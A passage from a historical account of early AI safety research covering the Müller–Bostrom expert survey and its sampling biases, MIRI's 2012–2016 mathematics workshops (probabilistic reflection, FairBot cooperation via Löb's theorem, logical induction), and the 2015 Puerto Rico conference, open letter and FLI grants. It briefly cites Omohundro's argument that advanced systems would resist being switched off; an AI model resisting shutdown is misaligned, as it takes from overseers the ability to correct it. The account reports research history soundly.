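Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey online in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent their questions to four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki, attendees of the two Oxford events of 2012, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. The last column below is the sum of each group's average probabilities for a bad and an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity.

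| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | About 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | No figure given |
| Thessaloniki attendees | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts attendees | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
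| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All four groups of 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The combined date of 2040 does not represent the view of AI experts in general. Many people attend an AGI conference because they already believe that AGI is feasible and worth their time. Those who attended the Oxford events were also more than six times as likely to answer as the Greek researchers, and they gave 72 of the 170 answers. The combined median was the same as the Oxford group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. A simple average of the four medians would be 2047.

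Some sceptics also refused to take part. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, was one of them, and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To test whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Their answers did not suggest that the missing respondents expected later dates, though the sample was too small to be strong evidence.

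Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the averages, which made the dates earlier still. This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only 7 people answered "never", but 28 did so for the 90% date. Counting those 28 answers as later than every named year would push the 90% median beyond 2075.

Forecasts of human-level AI can vary widely depending on which meeting's attendees are asked. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth in 2006, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never. This question set a higher bar than FHI's, which explains some of the gap, but the audience was also very different. At the 2009 AGI conference, 21 attendees gave a median date of 2045 for a 50% chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel prize.

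The bias in the FHI survey seems to have affected its results on danger more than its results on dates. The most cited authors' 50% date for human-level machine intelligence was only ten years later than the Oxford attendees'. But the Oxford group gave an average probability of 24% to an existential catastrophe, against 8% among the most cited authors. The Oxford group also gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them, while the most cited authors gave 50%. A reader of the combined results could therefore have overestimated how worried the field's leading researchers were. Sandberg and Bostrom had acknowledged this sort of problem in 2011, when they called their respondents "an already self-selected group".

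### From the meetings to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the ideas of these years to a much larger audience, and the meetings contributed to it in two traceable ways. Omohundro's 2008 paper was the starting point for the argument about instrumental convergence, though he had already spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit and might well have published the idea without a workshop in Memphis. Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents were told that the results would be used in the book, depended on meetings much more directly, since 115 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences that FHI or Müller had organised or hosted.

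The AAAI panel's main legacy was a proposal for a permanent programme at Stanford, with a new panel reporting every five years on AI's effects on people and society. Horvitz (2014) describes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* how the AAAI panel led him to propose the programme, and suggests 18 topics for it, including loss of control. He still thought research might reassure people by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible, but he also asked what could be done in advance to make those outcomes less likely. This was a more open position than the panel's in 2009.

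Horvitz and Selman also joined the scientific organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows four more members of their panel: Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes and Margaret Boden, who had also spoken at AGI-12. By then, these researchers had been thinking about the long-term effects of AI, at least occasionally, for six years.

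In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for Puerto Rico, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work after more than 50 years of effort. Systems could now "see" and "hear", so they could use older planning and reasoning methods in the real world. He did not mention any argument he had heard at a meeting, so his account does not show that the panel changed researchers' minds. More of his colleagues now saw human-level AI approaching, but they had no consensus on what to do about it.

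## The research workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2016

MIRI had settled on its response to human-level AI more than two years before Selman spoke in Puerto Rico. Its researchers doubted that anyone could make a very capable system safe without a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should decide, predict and reason about itself. They called work on such an account "agent foundations". From November 2012, a month before MIRI sold the Singularity Summit, they did much of this work at small workshops with outside mathematicians. These workshops offer better evidence than most meetings about what a meeting contributes, because mathematicians write down their results and usually say who had which idea.

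### How the workshops ran

MIRI invited people it knew and also took applications. The nine participants announced for its seventh workshop had all attended earlier ones, but MIRI (2014) asked anyone with a strong background in mathematics to apply for a later date. Each workshop started from a few open problems. In a strategy conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a batch of such problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft. Participants worked on the problems together for about a week, usually in Berkeley. They wrote up whatever had worked as a blog post, a technical report or a paper, and often took unfinished ideas to the next workshop.

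MIRI's list of these meetings, *Research Workshops*, has 23 entries from November 2012 to December 2016. Four are part of a colloquium series and give only the participants' institutions. The other 19 workshops had a combined attendance of 191, made up of 83 different people.

| Workshops | Number | Length | People at each | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to May 2014 | 7 | One week to three weeks | 4 to 13 | Logic, probability, decision theory |
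| Introductory workshops, May to August 2015 | 6 | Three days | 9 to 11 | Decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, reasoning about smarter successors |
| Colloquium series, May and June 2016 | 4 | One or two days | 9 to 12 institutions | Transparency, robustness, human preferences, systems with several agents |
| Other workshops of 2016 | 6 | Three days | 8 to 13 | Machine learning (3), agent foundations (2), self-reference in theorem provers (1) |

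The early workshops suited people who already knew the problems, while the six introductory workshops were for newcomers. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six.

MIRI also reimbursed the expenses of people who organised their own workshops, through a programme called MIRIx. According to MIRI, such a workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading its papers together and going out to dinner. MIRI hoped to interest more people in AI safety and to find participants for its main workshops and people to hire. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a more ambitious workshop, at which Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord and six others worked on a technical agenda for the field. After a more modest one, a blogger called qmaurmann (2014) wrote a post about probability and self-reference. Quinn Maurmann, presumably the same person, attended one of MIRI's introductory workshops the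 following May, so MIRIx may have brought in at least one participant.

The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI reached further into the academic mainstream. FHI and four universities, including Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, had people at all four workshops, and Google and IBM researchers attended the one on transparency. The workshops covered subjects that a machine learning researcher might already care about, such as how to make a system fail gracefully and detectably.

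### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

The first workshop had only four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. They worked on a problem with programs that rewrite themselves. Such a program has to judge whether its own reasoning is reliable, but there are logical limits on how far any formal system can do that.

Alfred Tarski proved one of these limits in the 1930s. He showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of the language. Such a predicate would lead to the liar's paradox, because someone could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the paper that came out of the workshop, starts from Tarski's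 result.

The four researchers replaced truth with a function, P, that gives every sentence a probability from 0 to 1. The language contains a symbol for P, so sentences can mention the probabilities of other sentences. Ideally, P would be exactly right about itself. For example, if P gave a sentence a probability of 0.7, it would give a probability of 1 to the statement that it had done so.

A probabilistic liar rules this out. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1".

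- Suppose P(G) is 1. A system with exact knowledge of P would be certain that P(G) is 1. It would therefore be certain that G is false, and P(G) would have to be 0.
- Suppose P(G) is less than 1. The system would be certain of that too. But this is exactly what G asserts, so P(G) would have to be 1.

Both cases end in contradiction. The researchers' solution was to ask for slightly less than exact knowledge. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

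if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore represent its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not necessarily exactly.

This changes one of the two cases. P(G) still cannot be less than 1, because there would then be a fraction b between P(G) and 1, and the system would be certain that P(G) was below b and hence that G was true. But P(G) can now be 1. The principle makes the system certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but not that P(G) is 1. The system can consistently hold the mistaken belief about itself that P(G) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal, an amount greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

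In a post about an early draft of the paper, MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but it gives no way to compute one. Participants in a July 2013 workshop then found a problem with a related hope, that a system could learn mathematical generalisations from examples. They proved that a method which becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" can end up giving zero probability to true statements of a more complex form. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has that form.

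In the conversation published in October 2013, Muehlhauser described Christiano's approach as the result of the November workshop. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of a talk Christiano gave at Harvard, more precisely credits him with the idea and a series of workshops with developing it. The draft has four authors, the same four people who attended the November workshop, though Christiano might have finished the work alone.

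### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

The best-known paper from the workshops is *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper considers a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they choose.

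Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but it is brittle. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end.

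FairBot avoids both problems by searching for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Provided that arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

When two FairBots meet, both might find proofs and cooperate, or neither might find one and both defect. Each outcome looks consistent, but the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem determines which one occurs. The theorem is that if a formal system containing arithmetic can prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ", it can also prove φ.

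Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, A holds if and only if B is provable, and B holds if and only if A is provable.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, if A and B are each provable, then B and A both hold. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
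4. Arithmetic can itself prove step 3, which has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" as φ. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. By the same argument, two programs that defected exactly when they could prove that the other would defect would both defect. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic.

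FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against that program at no risk. To correct this weakness, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, but arithmetic alone cannot establish that no such proof exists. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

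The result depends on conditions that real players seldom meet. Each program must receive a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code, and may need to search for a very long time. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their work implied that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Critch's paper addressed the search problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, but these programs still have to read each other's code.

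Barasz and colleagues state that they developed the project at MIRI's three-week workshop in April 2013. According to MIRI's list, the participants were improving on earlier work by one of them, Patrick LaVictoire. The proof that two FairBots cooperate was older still, and Vladimir Slepnev had written it up in an unpublished draft. He did not attend the April workshop but came to the one in September. The April participants' contribution was therefore to generalise a known trick into a theory of a whole class of programs, and to publish it.

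Löb's theorem caused trouble elsewhere in MIRI's work. It means that a consistent system can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ" only when it can prove φ anyway. A program designed to replace itself with a successor using the same logic could rely on the successor's proofs if it could prove this for every φ. MIRI called the program's inability to do so the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a paper on the problem, credits the research to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, substantial refinements to the November 2012 workshop, and further refinements to the April 2013 workshop.

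### Results from between the workshops

Two later results were less closely connected to the workshops. In 2015 Christiano and two other participants in the April 2013 workshop, Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, published work on reflective oracles, which address an old problem in game theory. A player who learns about her opponents by updating probabilities must start by giving some probability to the strategy they actually use. But if they are modelling her in the same way, her strategy has to contain a model of theirs, which contains a model of hers, and so on.

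A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. Such a program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle can handle this because it answers at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. As with the reflection principle, a little uncertainty at the critical point prevents a contradiction.

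MIRI's list of workshop achievements includes items as small as a new toy problem but omits reflective oracles. The researchers who introduced them had worked together at a workshop two years earlier. Jan Leike, who joined Fallenstein and Taylor on a sequel in 2016, had attended workshops in November 2013 and June 2015. The workshops seem to have brought together a team that did this work at other times.

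Logical induction, which MIRI announced in 2016, has a clearer history. It concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as the value of a distant digit of π. Standard probability theory is little help because it requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of what she knows, including the digit's value.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, traces logical induction to two papers by MIRI researchers and their collaborators. One gave a method that respects logical relationships, so two claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns. Given enough digits of π, it assigns the same probability to a late digit being a 5 as to its being a 3. The simple ways of achieving these two aims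 turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. In the final version, probabilities behave like prices in a market for mathematical claims. No efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss, so the prices soon reflect any pattern that such a strategy could exploit.

MIRI's staff produced this result between workshops, but the workshops had helped MIRI find those staff. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of both earlier papers, was at the University of California, Los Angeles when he attended an introductory workshop on decision theory in May 2015. That October he published a technical report with five co-authors, three of whom had also attended introductory workshops that May or June.

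### Who stayed

MIRI's list of participants gives each person's employer or university. Nine people who first attended as outsiders are later listed as MIRI researchers.

| Person | First workshop listed | Affiliation then | First workshop listed as MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Bristol | May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin | May 2015 |
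| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | May 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | August 2016 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | University of California, Berkeley | August 2016 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | August 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | November 2017 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | November 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | November 2017 |

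Each person had joined by the date in the last column, and some had started months earlier. Soares rose fastest, from attending his first workshop in December 2013 to running the institute by 2016.

Of the eleven outside participants in the three-week workshop of April 2013, four went on to join MIRI, and three others, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Dewey, later helped Open Philanthropy evaluate MIRI. The weekend workshops of 2015 brought in 35 newcomers, of whom eight had returned for another listed workshop by the end of 2016 and two became staff. These figures are weak evidence that longer workshops recruit people better, because Fallenstein and LaVictoire had both arrived in 2013 with work of their own on MIRI's problems, and MIRI would probably have noticed them without a workshop. The case that a workshop made the difference is stronger for someone like Soares, who left a job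 at Google, though he too must have already had some interest in mathematical logic to spend a week of December on it.

### The Open Philanthropy review

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. It said this was hard because the work fell outside any established academic subfield. It asked MIRI for its five best papers or results from the previous 18 months. Each of the four written submissions had two reviewers from among the foundation's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two from an outside group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey, by then a programme officer at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

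The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They judged that, taken together, it was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

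One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better. They had extended a proof-checking program called HOL to reason about its own proofs, so that software could, in principle, verify a new version of itself before installing it. To get around the limits on self-trust, each version assumes slightly stronger axioms than the one it checks, so the initial assumptions limit the length of the chain of trusted successors. An outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

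Of the five papers, that one also has the strongest connection to the workshops. It applies an approach of Fallenstein's that participants in the April 2013 workshop had improved, and Kumar had attended the Oxford workshop that November. The review did not cover the reflection principle or FairBot. The foundation had asked for recent work by newer staff, partly because older papers might have involved Christiano, its adviser. Its verdict on MIRI's output in 2015 and 2016 is therefore not enough to judge how good the early workshops were.

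Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey had all been guests at MIRI's workshops, which might have made them too kind, though the overall verdict suggests this had little or no effect. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers, but the foundation thought this might be because he had considered the subject the longest.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and called most of the criticisms reasonable, but argued that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction. Soares admitted that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. After an outside reviewer found gaps in the proof in one of them, he accepted that it had been "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. His main defence was that MIRI deliberately studied questions that did not suit the standard methods of computer science, because other researchers would get to the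 rest without its help.

Soares and the advisers disagreed more deeply about AI itself. Compared with the advisers, Soares thought it would be much harder to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more likely that basic research would change which kind of AI came first. A reviewer could not settle either claim by checking a proof.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction was correct, but it made MIRI's work hard to test, since a bad review would not count against the work. Logical induction was a better test because outsiders could judge it without knowing MIRI's wider plans.

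Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to keep an unusual approach going in case its own assessment was wrong, and to recognise MIRI for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail. It also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on the problem for fear of being associated with MIRI.

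A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. This was a large change to base mainly on one reader's opinion, though the foundation had looked for such an opinion in 2016 and failed to find it.

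### The research line by 2026

MIRI had begun to hedge even before the review. In May 2016 it announced a second research programme, on machine learning, and three of its last five workshops that year were on that subject. The last meeting on its list is a weekend in July 2018 for research interns from MIRI and a Berkeley centre. MIRI closed the MIRIx programme in 2024. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, saved a copy of MIRI's publication list in March 2026. The paper at the top, from 2025, is about how much computing power it takes to improve AI algorithms, a subject far from Tarski's work in logic.

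AI has meanwhile advanced through deep learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought agent foundations research was least likely to help in that case. Nobody proves theorems about what the leading systems will do, and the systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. Soares had never expected practical systems to be based on logic, but he argued that a theory of good reasoning would still help people understand them. The workshops' results have not yet helped people understand any leading system.

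The mathematics from the workshops has held up better than the plan behind it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on AI agents that adapt to one another's strategies, includes an appendix that uses Löb's theorem to show that two copies of FairBot will cooperate, though each copy still has to read the other's code.

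## The Puerto Rico conference of 2015

MIRI's workshops had reached mathematicians, and the AAAI panel of 2009 had gathered leading AI researchers but no one from MIRI or FHI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit founded in Boston the year before, invited AI researchers as well as people from MIRI and FHI to San Juan, Puerto Rico. "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from 2 to 5 January and was FLI's first conference, as Galef (2015) notes in *January 2015 Newsletter*. Ten days after the conference closed, FLI had published an open letter and a list of research priorities, and had been promised $10 million to spend on those priorities.

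The conference was well timed. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Musk knew something of the industry, having invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2013, according to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars had also improved quickly after years of slow progress, so effects on society that had seemed distant now looked pressing.

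The Future of Life Institute wanted "the world's leading AI builders" to talk to one another and to experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify useful research. Nine of the eleven members of its scientific organising committee worked in AI, including all three founders of DeepMind, and none of the eleven came from MIRI or FHI. An AI researcher who might have ignored an invitation from Yudkowsky would have found it harder to ignore one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to MIRI and FHI, paid for the meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which he had co-founded, helped organise it.

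FLI admitted no press and applied the Chatham House Rule, and there is no public record of the discussions. Thirteen of the 17 scheduled speakers later let FLI publish their slides. Musk and Demis Hassabis were among the four who did not.

### The guests and the programme

The participant list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains biographies of 77 people. The table below groups each person by main occupation, although several fit two groups. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, was also an associate of FHI.

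| Background | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and related fields, including students | 19 | Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Richard Sutton |
| Researchers and founders at AI companies | 11 | Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Dileep George |
| Organisations concerned with existential risk (FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI) | 19 | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark |
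| Law, policy, ethics and philosophy | 8 | Ryan Calo, David Vladeck, Heather Roff |
| Economics and business research | 5 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, James Manyika |
| Investors, other entrepreneurs, other scientists and the rest | 15 | Elon Musk, Luke Nosek, Vernor Vinge |

People who worked on AI outnumbered those from the risk organisations by 30 to 19. Eleven of the 77 people on the list worked for Google or DeepMind, but none worked for Facebook, Microsoft or IBM, or in China. Some of the AI researchers were already familiar with the subject. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, both still graduate students, had attended MIRI's three-week workshop in 2013.

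The programme began with less contentious subjects. After an overview on Saturday morning, economists discussed how AI might affect jobs and how to spread its benefits. On Sunday morning Hassabis, George and Tom Mitchell spoke about when and how people might create human-level AI. The organisers asked people to save questions about machines' goals for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky joined a panel with Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and the roboticist Murray Shanahan.

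Monday's session dealt with law and ethics. As an example, the programme predicted that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks. On both full days, guests had more than two hours after lunch for small-group discussions or free time on the beach.

### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January, the date of Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might one day help to eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wanted computer scientists to work on this with economists,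 lawyers and philosophers, and said that useful research could start immediately.

The letter did not mention superintelligence, human-level AI or human extinction. Its closest reference was to "potential pitfalls". It did not call for a slowdown or regulation, or commit the signatories to doing any of the research themselves. Unlike the Asilomar statement of 1975, it offered no way to decide whether a project was safe enough to go ahead.

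This made the letter easy to sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatures on the day of release. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute counted more than 5,000 when it wrote up the conference. The total was nearly 7,000 when AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter 2015 issue. By 2026, FLI's website showed 11,251. The Future of Life Institute (2016) checked signatures by email and filtered out spam and duplicates, but confirmed only some of them further, through direct contact or a public declaration.

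The names matter more than the total, since by the winter the signatories included film-makers and futurists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning, signed without attending. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) claims that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed by the end. This is a slight exaggeration, or at least hard to confirm, since only 65 of the 77 listed participants appear among the early signatories in *AI Magazine*. The other 12 include Hanson, Google's general counsel Kent Walker, and Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, though they may have signed later.

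### The research priorities

The letter came with a longer document on research priorities, which Conn calls the key product of the conference. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) drafted both texts, which FHI says reflected many of the views participants expressed.

The document divides its proposals into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part covers AI's economic effects, law and ethics, and the computer science of reliable systems. It distinguishes four technical problems, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

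- Verification means proving that the car's software meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a car which meets the specification does not still behave in ways nobody wanted.
- Security means keeping attackers from taking over the car.
- Control means that a person can step in and correct the car once it is on the road.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Control becomes much harder if, as Omohundro had argued, such systems would resist being switched off. Software engineers who had never thought about superintelligence would already have recognised the headings, so the document could present MIRI's and FHI's concerns as harder versions of familiar problems. Researchers could also support the agenda for its short-term half alone.

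### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

According to Conn, Musk promised $10 million at the end of the conference. FLI announced the pledge on 15 January, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quoted his reason the same day: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with them and would therefore fund research. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics and law.

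Musk already believed that AI could be dangerous before the San Juan meeting. He was an adviser to CSER and had warned about it at MIT months earlier. The meeting may have persuaded him that respected researchers would do something useful with his money. If Conn's date is right, he must have been responding to the people at the meeting, since the thousands of other signatures came later.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened grant applications on 22 January. By the end of March it had received about 300, requesting roughly $100 million in total, and it invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). On 1 July it announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. FLI had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for this round, and Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals.

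The largest grant amount given in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5 million, for an AI policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge and led by Bostrom. Among the other grantees, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Vincent Conitzer on systems that make moral judgments. Peter Asaro would study who is liable when autonomous machines cause harm. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of AI-driven weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Seth Baum planned to estimate the probabilities of the steps that might lead to superintelligence.

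Three teams planned to teach machines what people want by having them observe what people do. Owain Evans, who had attended the conference, pointed out that algorithms of this kind usually assume people choose the best available means to their ends. A machine making that assumption would conclude that someone who procrastinates over a tax return wants to pay the fine, which is not necessarily true. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for human mistakes such as procrastination when they infer a person's preferences.

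Deep learning, the approach behind the rapid progress that had made the conference timely, was under-represented among the grant winners. Open Philanthropy thought the application process might be part of the reason. It noted that FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Together with the long application, this made applying less worthwhile, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Many projects received around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

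### Where the grants led

AI researchers had long used probability to handle "known unknowns", such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Dietterich, then AAAI's president, said his grant would launch work on situations that a system's designers had not imagined. He aimed to build systems that would notice when they were in such a situation, act cautiously and ask a person for help.

Christiano proposed that a system do what a human operator would have done if she had been involved in the decision. Constant supervision is slow and expensive, but an unsupervised system with a fixed goal may pursue the wrong one. His approach was meant to avoid both problems. It depended on the system predicting the operator correctly, and on the operator being able to judge tasks too complex for her to understand unaided. A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion on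 the forum Less Wrong, said that Christiano later worked on alignment at OpenAI for years. He had worked on related problems before Puerto Rico, so the grant probably did not bring him into the field.

The University of Oxford expected the award for Bostrom's centre to make FHI the world's largest institute studying the prospect of smarter-than-human machines (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). The award expanded an institute that had already studied the subject for years. FHI closed in 2024.

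Steinhardt used FLI's support to hold a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. Open Philanthropy judged in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that the workshop had helped the field grow. The workshop could reach researchers who would not have been invited to Puerto Rico.

FLI reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops in the first year and a half. These totals do not show how much of the work was new. Open Philanthropy tried to estimate that, though with low confidence and mostly without naming projects:

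| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Especially promising for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without this grant round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |

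Benya Fallenstein's grant is a plausible example of the last group, since MIRI already employed Fallenstein to study how a system can trust its own successors. But Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about established academics describing their existing research as safety work, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. Alex Aiken's team, for example, planned to build software that generates AI algorithms together with proofs that they are correct. Such proofs could make AI more trustworthy, but a computer scientist might want them for reasons unrelated to the risks discussed in San Juan.

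### Did AI researchers change their minds?

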